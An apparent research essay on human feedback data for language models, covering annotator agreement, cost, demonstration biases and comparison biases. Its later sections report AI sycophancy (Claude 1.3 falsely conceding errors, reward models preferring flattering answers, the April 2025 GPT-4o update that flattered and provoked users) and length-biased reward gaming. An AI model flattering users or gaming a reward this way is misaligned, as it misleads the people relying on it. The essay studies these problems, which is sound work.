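People also judge poorly when they have nothing to compare. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) discussed experiments in which listeners heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was. He measured their performance in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. As the set of tones grew, the information in the answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits per judgement, roughly what a listener would supply by sorting tones into six categories without error.

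Stewart, Brown and Chater proposed an explanation in their 2005 paper, *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*. In their model, people have no lasting internal scale for loudness or pitch. They judge each tone by how it differs from the previous one and by the feedback they received on that one. If that is right, a person who scores items out of ten is also comparing each item with the one before it.

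Unlike tones that differ only in pitch, poems and pictures differ in several ways at once, and Miller also reported that people can exceed the limit when judging such things. His figure is therefore a reason to distrust fine distinctions on a single scale, such as 71 against 74 out of 100, but it doesn't show that people can't give useful marks.

Schools now use comparisons for marking. Teachers choose the better of two essays, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a mark for each essay. Supporters report high reliability without a detailed marking scheme, but critics have questioned how the reliability figures arise. Many of these systems are adaptive: they pair essays whose current scores are close, since those choices seem most informative. An essay that wins early by luck is then mostly paired with other high-ranked essays, and the comparisons that would expose the mistake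 never take place. In 2015, the examinations researcher Tom Bramley used simulations to show that adaptive pairing inflates the usual reliability statistic and can make even random judgements look fairly reliable.

The same caution applies to reward models when developers choose which pairs to ask about, as Christiano and colleagues did. Estimating reliability fairly requires new judgements on pairs that nobody selected for the purpose. Even that estimate would measure only how much the judges agree, and they could all be wrong.

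### Comparing against scoring

Is a comparison better data than a score? Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on seven tasks, with 100 crowd workers per task. They assigned each worker at random to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. Then they converted the numbers into comparisons, so that they could count errors in the same way for both groups. A revised version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives these results:

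| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
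| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "errors" there means how often workers disagreed with one another. The times are medians for answering a whole set of questions.

In six of the seven tasks, working out which item was better from people's scores produced more errors than asking them to compare the items directly. This suggests that people don't compare things by privately scoring each one and subtracting, because the scores would then be at least as accurate as the comparisons. Comparing also avoids the problem that some people mark generously and others harshly.

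The exception is judging taglines, where comparing did no better than scoring. This makes the findings harder to apply to language models, because judging taglines is the task most like judging a chatbot's writing. Workers disagreed on taglines in 44% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The 2014 version had comparing narrowly ahead on taglines, at 29% against 31%, so the safest reading is that the experiment found no clear difference on that task.

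Fewer errors don't settle the matter, because each comparison also says less than a number does. Suppose that people make $n$ judgements spread evenly over $d$ items, and that scores have random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Each item gets $n/d$ scores, so the average squared error in its estimated quality is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

For comparisons with noise $\sigma$, Shah and colleagues prove that the error of the best possible method lies between two multiples of $\sigma^2 d/n$. The multiples depend on the noise and on how widely the items differ in quality, but not on $d$ or $n$. So collecting more data never changes which method is better. They advise trying both on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing.

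The theory doesn't yet establish how much less noisy comparisons have to be. In the 2014 version, the upper multiple is more than 400,000 times the lower one. The experiments are more useful. With data from five workers at a time, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, but slightly increased it for spelling mistakes, from 0.350 to 0.358. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks where the researchers could test this.

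This evidence supports asking people to choose between options instead of scoring them, and most developers already ask for choices. We can learn very little about demonstrations from it, because scoring and comparing are both ways of judging, and nobody in these experiments had to write a tagline.

### How often annotators agree

Judges often disagree, which suggests that judging isn't easy. In Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, the annotators who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and annotators from a separate group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect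 agreement.

That figure is compatible with very different situations:

- Every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently finds it 84% of the time. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%.
- Everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs, and the rest are so close that people choose at random.
- The annotators never make mistakes, but 84% of them have one taste and 16% have the opposite taste.

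In the first situation, a majority vote of three annotators would be right 93% of the time, so paying for more judgements is worthwhile. In the second, extra votes on the close pairs don't improve the labels. In the third, a vote settles every pair the way the larger group prefers. A developer who knows only the agreement rate can't tell which situation they are in, although having the same people judge the same pairs again would help.

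There is no comparable figure for demonstrations. Two good writers will almost never produce the same answer, even if both are reliable. Judges are clearly better than chance, but we can't conclude from these numbers that they are more consistent than writers.

### What the data costs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, collected published prices for human data. A written demonstration costs $0.50 to $1.00 and a comparison costs $0.67, so a demonstration can be anywhere from about 25% cheaper to about 50% more expensive. When they used GPT-4o instead of people, they paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison.

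The small price gap for human work is probably misleading. The price for written examples comes from Dynabench, a 2021 project that collected examples for testing language models, and these may not resemble the long, careful answers an assistant should give. A 300-word answer might take a writer 15 minutes, while a judge reading 240 words a minute could read two such answers in two and a half minutes, a sixth of the time. But the difference in time shrinks quickly if the judge has to look anything up.

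Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter also simulated different prices, with demonstrations costing from ten times as much as comparisons down to a fifth as much. They used data on school mathematics and instruction-following, and models with 8 billion parameters. At most prices, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. It was better to spend most of the budget on demonstrations when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. Models had generated the training data for these tasks, so the results measure how useful each kind of data is, not how easily people can supply it.

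Prices per item also don't reflect how quickly comparisons lose value as the model changes, which can make a delayed delivery almost useless. Lambert describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches because both sides are still working out the instructions. He thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on comparisons that never reach a final model. Human demonstrations are less urgent, since developers use them on a pretrained model and they don't have to match its current outputs.

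### What the data tells

A comparison without ties yields at most one bit of information, and noise reduces that. If the two answers are equally likely to be better, a judge who is right 84% of the time provides about 0.37 bits, while one who is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03 bits.

A ranking contains less information than its number of comparisons suggests. An InstructGPT annotator who ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but together they contain at most 18.5 bits, because nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders. Ranking more answers at once also adds noise, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites a recommendation to offer people no more than seven options.

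By the same measure, a score from 0 to 100 could contain up to 6.7 bits, though people would supply only about 2.5 if Miller's limit for tones applied. Some developers use an eight-step scale to ask annotators how strongly they prefer the better answer, which could yield three bits. But Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this rating to a simple choice before training the reward model.

A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 50%, the answer contains 200 bits that the model did not already have. Most of those bits probably concern incidental wording, such as whether a sentence begins with "However" or "But", and nobody knows how many concern what makes the answer good. The little information in a comparison is about which answer somebody preferred.

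### When judges can't check

In the spelling task above, workers had to say which of two paragraphs contained more misspelt words. The task needed no expertise and involved no deception, yet workers were wrong 40% of the time, and it was the slowest of the seven tasks. A judge who compares two long reports does the same kind of work, except that an invented statistic is much harder to spot than a misspelling.

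Expert work can be hard to judge even when it is short. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had a language model choose between secure and vulnerable versions of computer code. It chose the secure version in 45% of 300 pairs, which is no better than chance. They point out that the surface of the text gives little indication of whether code is secure. Their judge was a model, but a person who doesn't know the relevant vulnerabilities has the same problem.

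Deceptive answers are worse because the judges' errors all favor the same answer. Suppose one answer is sound and the other is more polished but contains a hidden flaw that each judge has a 30% chance of noticing. Judges who miss the flaw choose the polished answer. A single judge then chooses correctly 30% of the time, while a majority of five does so only 16% of the time. Adding judges therefore lowers accuracy, and training on their choices rewards the flaws they miss. Real judges make systematic errors of this kind.

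Showing may well be easier than judging when faults are hard to see. A historian who writes a page about her own subject knows where each statement came from. To check a model's page, she has to trace every claim, including those about things she has never studied. A sudoku is the opposite, since anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two but may need an hour to complete one. I expect judging to be easier when the faults are visible, as they usually are in a clumsy poem or an ugly picture.

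### Rubrics and written principles

One response, which became prominent in 2025 and 2026, is to have experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might require the answer to mention emergency services, ask how long the pain has lasted and avoid recommending a dose. Other people or a language model can then check any number of answers against the list, so the doctor doesn't have to write an ideal answer or read every pair.

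OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench, a 2025 test for which 262 doctors wrote criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. Developers can also train on rubrics by having a model apply them and using its scores as a reward.

Principles are more general than rubrics and apply to many prompts. The written positions in PALMS were principles that guided a writer, and the same text could guide a judge. Yao and colleagues argue for stating values explicitly because human comparisons contain inconsistencies and a model has trouble inferring a general rule from a limited number of choices. Outsiders can also read and dispute written rules.

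Krishnan and colleagues tested how much a few principles can capture, using principles written by language models rather than experts. One model proposed rules that might explain the choices in 20 preference pairs. The system grouped similar rules, tested them on other pairs and kept those that applied often and predicted well. Another model combined the remaining rules into a prompt, which guided a language model without further training. The researchers compared this with DPO on about 1,000 pairs.

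They also checked whether the principles could predict preferences in pairs that had played no part in writing them. A judge counted how many principles each answer satisfied, and the answer with the higher count was the predicted winner:

| Preference data | Judge without principles | Judge counting principles |
|---|---|---|
| Code with planted bugs | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Secure and vulnerable code | 45.0% | 66.7% |
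| Replies from a therapist | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Technical questions and answers | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 77.3% | 72.7% |

The principles helped most on security, where the judge had done poorly without them. They made it slightly less accurate on two of the other datasets, one of which had only 44 test pairs. A checklist seems most useful when it lists criteria the judge would otherwise miss, and it may distract a judge that already applies the right ones.

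When the researchers used the principles to guide a model's answers, the results looked better still. Their main judge, a model called GLM-5.1, preferred those answers to the DPO model's about 70% of the time on average across seven datasets. But this judge had agreed with the known preferences on only 12 of 20 test pairs from one dataset, and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The results also depended heavily on the judge. On Anthropic's data about general helpfulness, the guided model beat DPO 58% of the time when GLM-5.1 judged and 29% when a Gemma model did, with the same settings for writing the principles.

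The wording of the principles also mattered. When the system presented them as a paragraph describing a character, the guided model beat DPO 70% of the time on average across five datasets, according to the Gemma judge. With a numbered list from the same process, the model won 47% of the time. So people can agree with every principle in a set without knowing how a model will act on them.

Krishnan and colleagues concede that their method did poorly on general helpfulness, where it scored 0.55, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance, while DPO scored 0.70. They think preferences across such varied requests can't be reduced to a small set of rules. The problem of the tacit standard arises here too, because writing a rubric requires someone to say what makes an answer good, and researchers started collecting comparisons because people often can't say this.

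## What bias human demonstrations carry

A demonstrator only has to write a good answer, not explain what makes it good. But the model imitates everything in the text, including habits the writer never noticed. If a tutor opens every algebra explanation with a compliment, the model learns to do the same. Bias here means any consistent difference between what the demonstrators write and what the model's users would want.

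### Who writes

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. The respondents were young and well educated, and more of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American.

Volunteers are a different group. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open project in which more than 13,500 people wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages. Only 270 of them answered a survey that the organisers advertised on the project's chat server. For comparison, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes the people who helped train DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, mostly by judging its answers.

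| | InstructGPT | OpenAssistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 89% | 45% |
| Age | 74% under 35 | Median 26 | 48% under 35 |
| Background | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | Worldwide, writing mostly in English and Spanish | UK residents with English as their first language, 81% white |

"Human data" can therefore come from very different groups of people. The OpenAssistant figures are also uncertain, because the 2% of volunteers who responded were probably keener than the rest. Spanish was so well represented in the project because prominent people in Spanish machine learning had publicised it. A few very active users wrote a large share of the messages, so even an open project with thousands of volunteers can reflect a small group.

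Nationality may matter less than how a developer selects its writers. OpenAI screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cut-off of 75%. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which generally had to score six out of seven. Someone who disagreed with the researchers about what is offensive was therefore unlikely to be hired, whatever their nationality.

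The contractors also wrote 89% of the prompts in InstructGPT's demonstration training set, and the team sometimes made several training examples from a single instruction. The demonstrations therefore reflected the contractors' ideas about what people ask as well as how to answer. In the ranking data, by contrast, 80% of the prompts came from customers.

The writers' backgrounds don't prove that their answers were biased. A 26-year-old man can write a good answer about pensions, and neither the InstructGPT nor the OpenAssistant team measured how much the writers' backgrounds changed the models' answers. Some of a model's values also come from training before the demonstrations, as Johnson, Panai and colleagues argue about GPT-3's American values in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022).

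### What writers are told

Instructions can override the judgement of the people who write demonstrations. While InstructGPT's contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If the trained model was too obliging, that may have reflected the training instructions more than the contractors' own values.

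These effects reach the model. OpenAssistant's guidelines called for polite, concise and friendly replies that took safety into account. Kilcher and colleagues observed that models trained on the data followed the guidelines closely, though they give no figure for this.

Instructions also influence writers in unintended ways, because they usually contain examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. The instructions contained about eight examples on average. The most common wording in each set of instructions, such as "how long did", appeared on average in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the workers' questions. Sometimes it was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. In Quoref, a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to, about 36% of the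 examples and about 59% of the workers' questions began with "What is the name".

Perhaps people would have used those words anyway. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions:

| Share of questions with the dominant wording | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how long events last ("how long") | 38% | 68% |
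| Questions about who or what is meant ("what is the name") | 8% | 32% |

The examples also reduced variety. With them, the students used four different patterns instead of ten for the first task, and five instead of nine for the second. Only ten people took part, so the percentages are rough, but the effect is large. Some of the repetition is just the natural way to ask, as the 38% in the first row shows.

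When Parmar and colleagues trained a small model only on questions with the dominant wording, it scored an average of 55.9 on test questions with that wording and 42.2 on the others. With the full training data, the gap shrank from 13.7 points to 4.0, and for a model about three times as large, it was 1.4. More varied data and larger models both seem to help, and today's models are far larger than both models tested here, so the loss of accuracy may no longer be serious. But a model that answers correctly can still copy the style of the examples in the instructions given to the people who wrote its training data.

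### How writers write

People who follow the same instructions still write in recognisable ways. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant trained BERT, a small language model, to identify the five most prolific writers in each of three datasets. They scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means it found all of a writer's questions and never credited that writer with someone else's.

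On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with 132 writers, the model recognised writers' work with scores between 0.76 and 0.91. On OpenBookQA, a science test with 84 writers, it scored 0.8 at recognising the work of one person who had written 24% of the questions. Its scores were below 0.5 on MNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, for which 380 people had written over 400,000 examples.

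Writers' recognisable habits become a problem if a model learns them instead of the task. The researchers trained BERT on OpenBookQA without the questions of five less prolific writers, then tested it on those questions. They repeated this with five such groups. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random sample of the same size. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, accuracy was sometimes lower and sometimes higher.

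Geva and colleagues also tested whether the writers left out of the training set had just written harder questions. They took each of the most prolific writers in turn and moved up to 30% of that person's questions into the training set, keeping its size the same. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the person's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points. A few more examples from the same writer shouldn't have helped so much if the questions were just harder. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, perhaps because it had far more data and its writers had shared the work more evenly.

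On a test, a writer's influence shows up as a drop in accuracy on questions written by other people. No similar drop reveals a writer's influence on an assistant, because SFT trains the assistant to imitate its writers. If one of them tends to hedge every claim, a model that hedges more appears to have learned well.

### Whether a person wrote it

Since late 2022, writers have also been able to get a chatbot to do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words in June 2023. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and on summaries by ChatGPT, then applied it to the new ones. It attributed between 33% and 46% of them to a language model, depending on the confidence threshold.

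The sample was only 46 summaries from 44 workers, so the true share could have been much higher or lower. But the classifier passed one useful check, judging all five summaries typed without any pasting to be human.

A larger follow-up gave a similar result. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a site popular with researchers, had used a language model. They then tried to prevent this in an experiment with 720 people. The estimated share fell from 27.6% with no restrictions to 15.9% when they told workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers afterwards was not much use, since only 11 of the 31 whom the researchers caught through clear signs, such as finishing impossibly fast, admitted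 it.

Quality control may make the problem worse. The summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, and were much more alike. A buyer who keeps only the best-looking submissions could therefore end up selecting the machine-written ones and paying human prices for less varied text.

The 2023 estimates are old, and nobody has a reliable figure for paid demonstrations in 2026. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that about a third of the Prolific participants they surveyed said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. Later in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an automated survey-taker he had built passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. This shows that machine answers can get through, but he did not measure how many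 do.

Developers who openly buy model-written demonstrations know what they are getting, including the risk that a model trained on them inherits traits from the model that generated them. Undisclosed chatbot use by human writers is worse for developers who are paying for a variety of human views. If twenty writers consult the same chatbot, the variety in their demonstrations may be closer to that of a single writer.

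### Forty writers

The number of writers limits how well a dataset can represent the public. Suppose 10% of people have a habit, such as explaining everything as if to a beginner, that appears in everything they write. A developer picks 40 writers at random and asks each for 25 demonstrations, 1,000 in all.

On average, 10% of the demonstrations will show the habit. But a particular set of 40 people may contain two with the habit, or seven. If $p$ is the share of the public with the habit and $W$ is the number of writers, the standard deviation of the share in the dataset is

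$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{W}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{40}} = 0.047$$

or about 4.7 percentage points. If each of the 1,000 demonstrations had its own writer, it would be only 0.9 points. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula, so asking the same 40 people for 10,000 examples would not help.

In about one case in 25, at least eight of the 40 writers will have the habit, at least doubling its share in the data and then in the model.

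The calculation assumes that everyone writes the same number of examples. When they don't, $1/W$ should be replaced with the sum of the squares of the writers' shares. If one of the 40 writes 24% of the examples, as the busiest writer of OpenBookQA did, and the others divide the rest equally, the set is about as representative as one written by 14 people who contribute equally.

| Who writes the 1,000 demonstrations | Standard deviation of the habit's share |
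|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one each | 0.9 points |
| 40 people, 25 each | 4.7 points |
| 40 people, one of whom writes 24% | 8.1 points |
| 4 people, 250 each | 15 points |
| 1 person | 30 points |

When specialists handle their own topics, fewer people write the answers on each topic. If four of the 40 writers are nurses who answer all the medical questions, the medical answers have the 15-point spread shown in the table for a set written by four people. The model can learn to show the nurses' habits whenever someone asks about health, even if those habits are rare in the dataset as a whole.

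This is why small sets are more exposed to the habits of individual writers. A developer could in principle find 1,000 people to write one demonstration each, but training so many people for so little work would be expensive, and the set would lose the consistency that makes a small set attractive. PALMS used a single professional writer, which corresponds to the last row of the table, so no other writers' demonstrations diluted any habits that writer had.

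If the developer has the model always give its most probable answer, the model tends to drop habits that only a minority of the writers have, as it does with individual writers' mistakes. With 40 randomly chosen writers, a habit found in 10% of people has almost no chance of being shared by a majority of them. The chance is 2.8% with three writers and 10% with one. Because there are so many possible habits, a single writer is sure to have several unusual ones.

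A curator's taste affects every example in a demonstration set. Suppose 1,000 people submit far more demonstrations than the developer needs, and 10% of the submissions show a certain habit. Among the accepted demonstrations, that share rises to about 18% if the curator is twice as likely to accept submissions with the habit, and falls to about 5% if the curator is half as likely to. Adding more writers doesn't average this bias out. LIMA, for instance, filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, whoever wrote them. People who choose training pictures for image generators have similar influence.

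### Facts that the writer knows and the model doesn't

A demonstration can mislead a model even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a historian answers a question about a minor canal by writing that it opened in 1794, and the model saw almost nothing about this canal in pretraining. SFT still raises the probability of "1794". The model could memorise the date, but it may also learn to answer all such questions with a confident date, whether or not it has any basis for one. It may then invent a year when a user asks about another obscure canal. Researchers call such invented statements hallucinations.

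The opposite problem occurs when the historian doesn't know the date and says so, but the model could have given it correctly. Training on that demonstration teaches the model to withhold information it has. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 lecture. The right demonstration depends on what information the model already has, which the writer can't see.

Diligent writers may well widen the gap between what demonstrations contain and what the model knows. OpenAssistant's volunteers often did outside research before they replied as the assistant, which presumably made their answers more useful but also added many facts that the models lacked.

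In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one of Google's models on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers it could already give. The model learned unfamiliar answers more slowly than familiar ones, and its accuracy on questions about other facts fell roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar answers it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this loss. Training only on the facts the model recalled most reliably gave worse results than also including facts it recalled less reliably.

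This probably matters more for small sets, since developers tend to train on them many times. OpenAI, for example, trained InstructGPT's SFT models on the demonstrations for 16 passes. A model learns unfamiliar facts late, so repeated passes give it more chances to learn the bad lesson. This is an inference, though, because the experiment used short questions with one-line answers, while a set like LIMA consists mostly of long answers.

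Later work has tried to close the gap. Kang, Wallace and colleagues, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model answers unfamiliar questions much as it was trained to answer the unfamiliar examples in its finetuning data. If it was trained to admit ignorance on those examples, it does the same on new unfamiliar questions. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, used the pretrained model's own answers as demonstrations for factual requests and human answers for the rest, so that SFT would not train the model to state facts it hadn't learned. This reduces the mismatch because humans no longer write the answers that depend most on knowledge.

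Demonstrations probably don't cause all of these errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining already produces them and that they persist because most tests reward a lucky guess but give no credit for "I don't know". If this is right, even perfectly matched demonstrations would remove only part of the problem.

### What a small set allows

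Much of this bias is easier to address in a small set because people can audit the set and, as with PALMS, dispute its published positions. For example, anyone can count how often answers open with a compliment, and a writer can then revise those answers in an afternoon.

A developer can also choose its writers rather than recruit them at random. If it knows about the habit in the example above, it can recruit four people who have it and 36 who don't, which removes the 4.7-point spread. This works for things a developer can ask about, such as language or profession, but is harder for characteristics that employment law protects. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt comfortable identifying.

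Some of the remedies are easy to apply. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each writer a different random selection of examples from a growing pool, so that no single pattern dominates. Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on examples from people who wrote none of its training data. With a small set, a developer could also train the model 40 times, leaving out a different writer each time, to see whose habits it had picked up. This is realistic because SFT on a thousand examples takes little compute.

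Reading the examples is less reliable. An auditor may notice that a fifth of the answers are condescending, but can't tell from the answers alone that only a tenth of the public would write that way. Auditors who share the writers' background may not notice the condescension. Reading the answers also wouldn't have revealed the new associations that PALMS produced. Audits are much better for checking whether the examples follow the stated positions than for finding biases that those positions don't mention.

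Another option is to have the public write the examples, as OpenAssistant did. On a set of standard language tests, Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model, improved from 72.3 to 74.0 after supervised fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations, while Pythia, a smaller model, stayed at 60.3. Some users said the models sounded less robotic than commercial ones, though this evidence is anecdotal.

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) has a much better spread of languages. About 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote or edited some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. But participation was again uneven, and in many languages a few people made most of the contributions. For a speaker of one of those languages, Aya may be closer to a dataset written by four people than to one written by 3,000. The Aya model was also trained on a great deal of translated and reformatted data, so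 we can't tell from its performance how much the volunteers' answers contributed.

More recent efforts to involve a wider public have tended to ask for judgements instead of demonstrations. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), 1,095 people rated model-written answers. Even a group that large can still be unrepresentative. About 44% of them were 30 or younger, and only 4% were over 60.

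## What bias human comparisons carry

Asking people to judge answers instead of writing them removes some of the bias in demonstrations, because the judges' own pet phrases can't get into the data. But judges have biases too, such as favouring longer answers, and preference optimisation can turn a slight bias in the judges into a strong one in the model.

Suppose a model writes a long answer half the time and an equally good short one the other half, but judges pick the long one in 60% of comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, the long answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. Training on that reward raises the share of long answers to 60% at $\beta = 1$, 69% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. SFT on a dataset in which 60% of the answers were long would produce long answers 60% of the time.

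### Length and formatting

Longer answers often deserve to win comparisons because they cover more, but favoring them becomes a bias when length replaces content. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. A language model judged the results, though, so the bias toward length may have affected the final test as well as the training.

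Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how strongly length affects such a judge's choices. A version of GPT-4 beat its own ordinary answers 23% of the time when asked to be concise and 64% when asked to be verbose. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, and used it to calculate what the judge would have chosen had the lengths been equal. This narrowed the range of win rates to between 42% and 52%. Such a correction also removes any credit a longer answer had earned by being more complete.

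People's votes show a similar pattern. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headings, lists and bold type to the calculation of the site's Bradley–Terry scores. Length had by far the largest effect, and controlling for style noticeably changed the models' ranking.

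### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a false belief or praising a poor poem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human comparisons encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most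 predictive features. But truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and paired a correction of each with a convincing, sycophantic answer that endorsed it. They picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, which made the test severe. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the error higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions these still lost 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything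 up, so when sycophantic answers won, it must have been by persuading the workers rather than flattering them.

It is less clear how much of this bias reaches the finished model. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. When the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed.

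A newer analysis suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than its reputation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid, in three sets of human comparisons:

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
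|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The gap in the last two rows is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Invalid moral claims are the most revealing case, and results for them differ completely between the datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so someone who has just defended their own bad behaviour also votes on the reply. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values and used annotators in five countries. The bias seems to depend a good deal on who judges and what the developer asks of them.

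Weak preferences can still matter. Leaving out ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 59% of pairs in each of the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the length example. Much of that agreement is with valid claims, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model could learn from it that agreement is rewarded in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification in an ideal case with unlimited data and exact training, and concludes that sycophancy is a feature of the preferences themselves, not a failure of reward modelling. If so, collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only measure the bias more precisely. The paper's proposed correction is still untested.

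Inappropriate agreement has causes other than human comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points, without further training.

### The GPT-4o update

This bias reached the public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o that was fully live on 25 April flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

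The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, but in both cases users are largely judging whether they like what they see.

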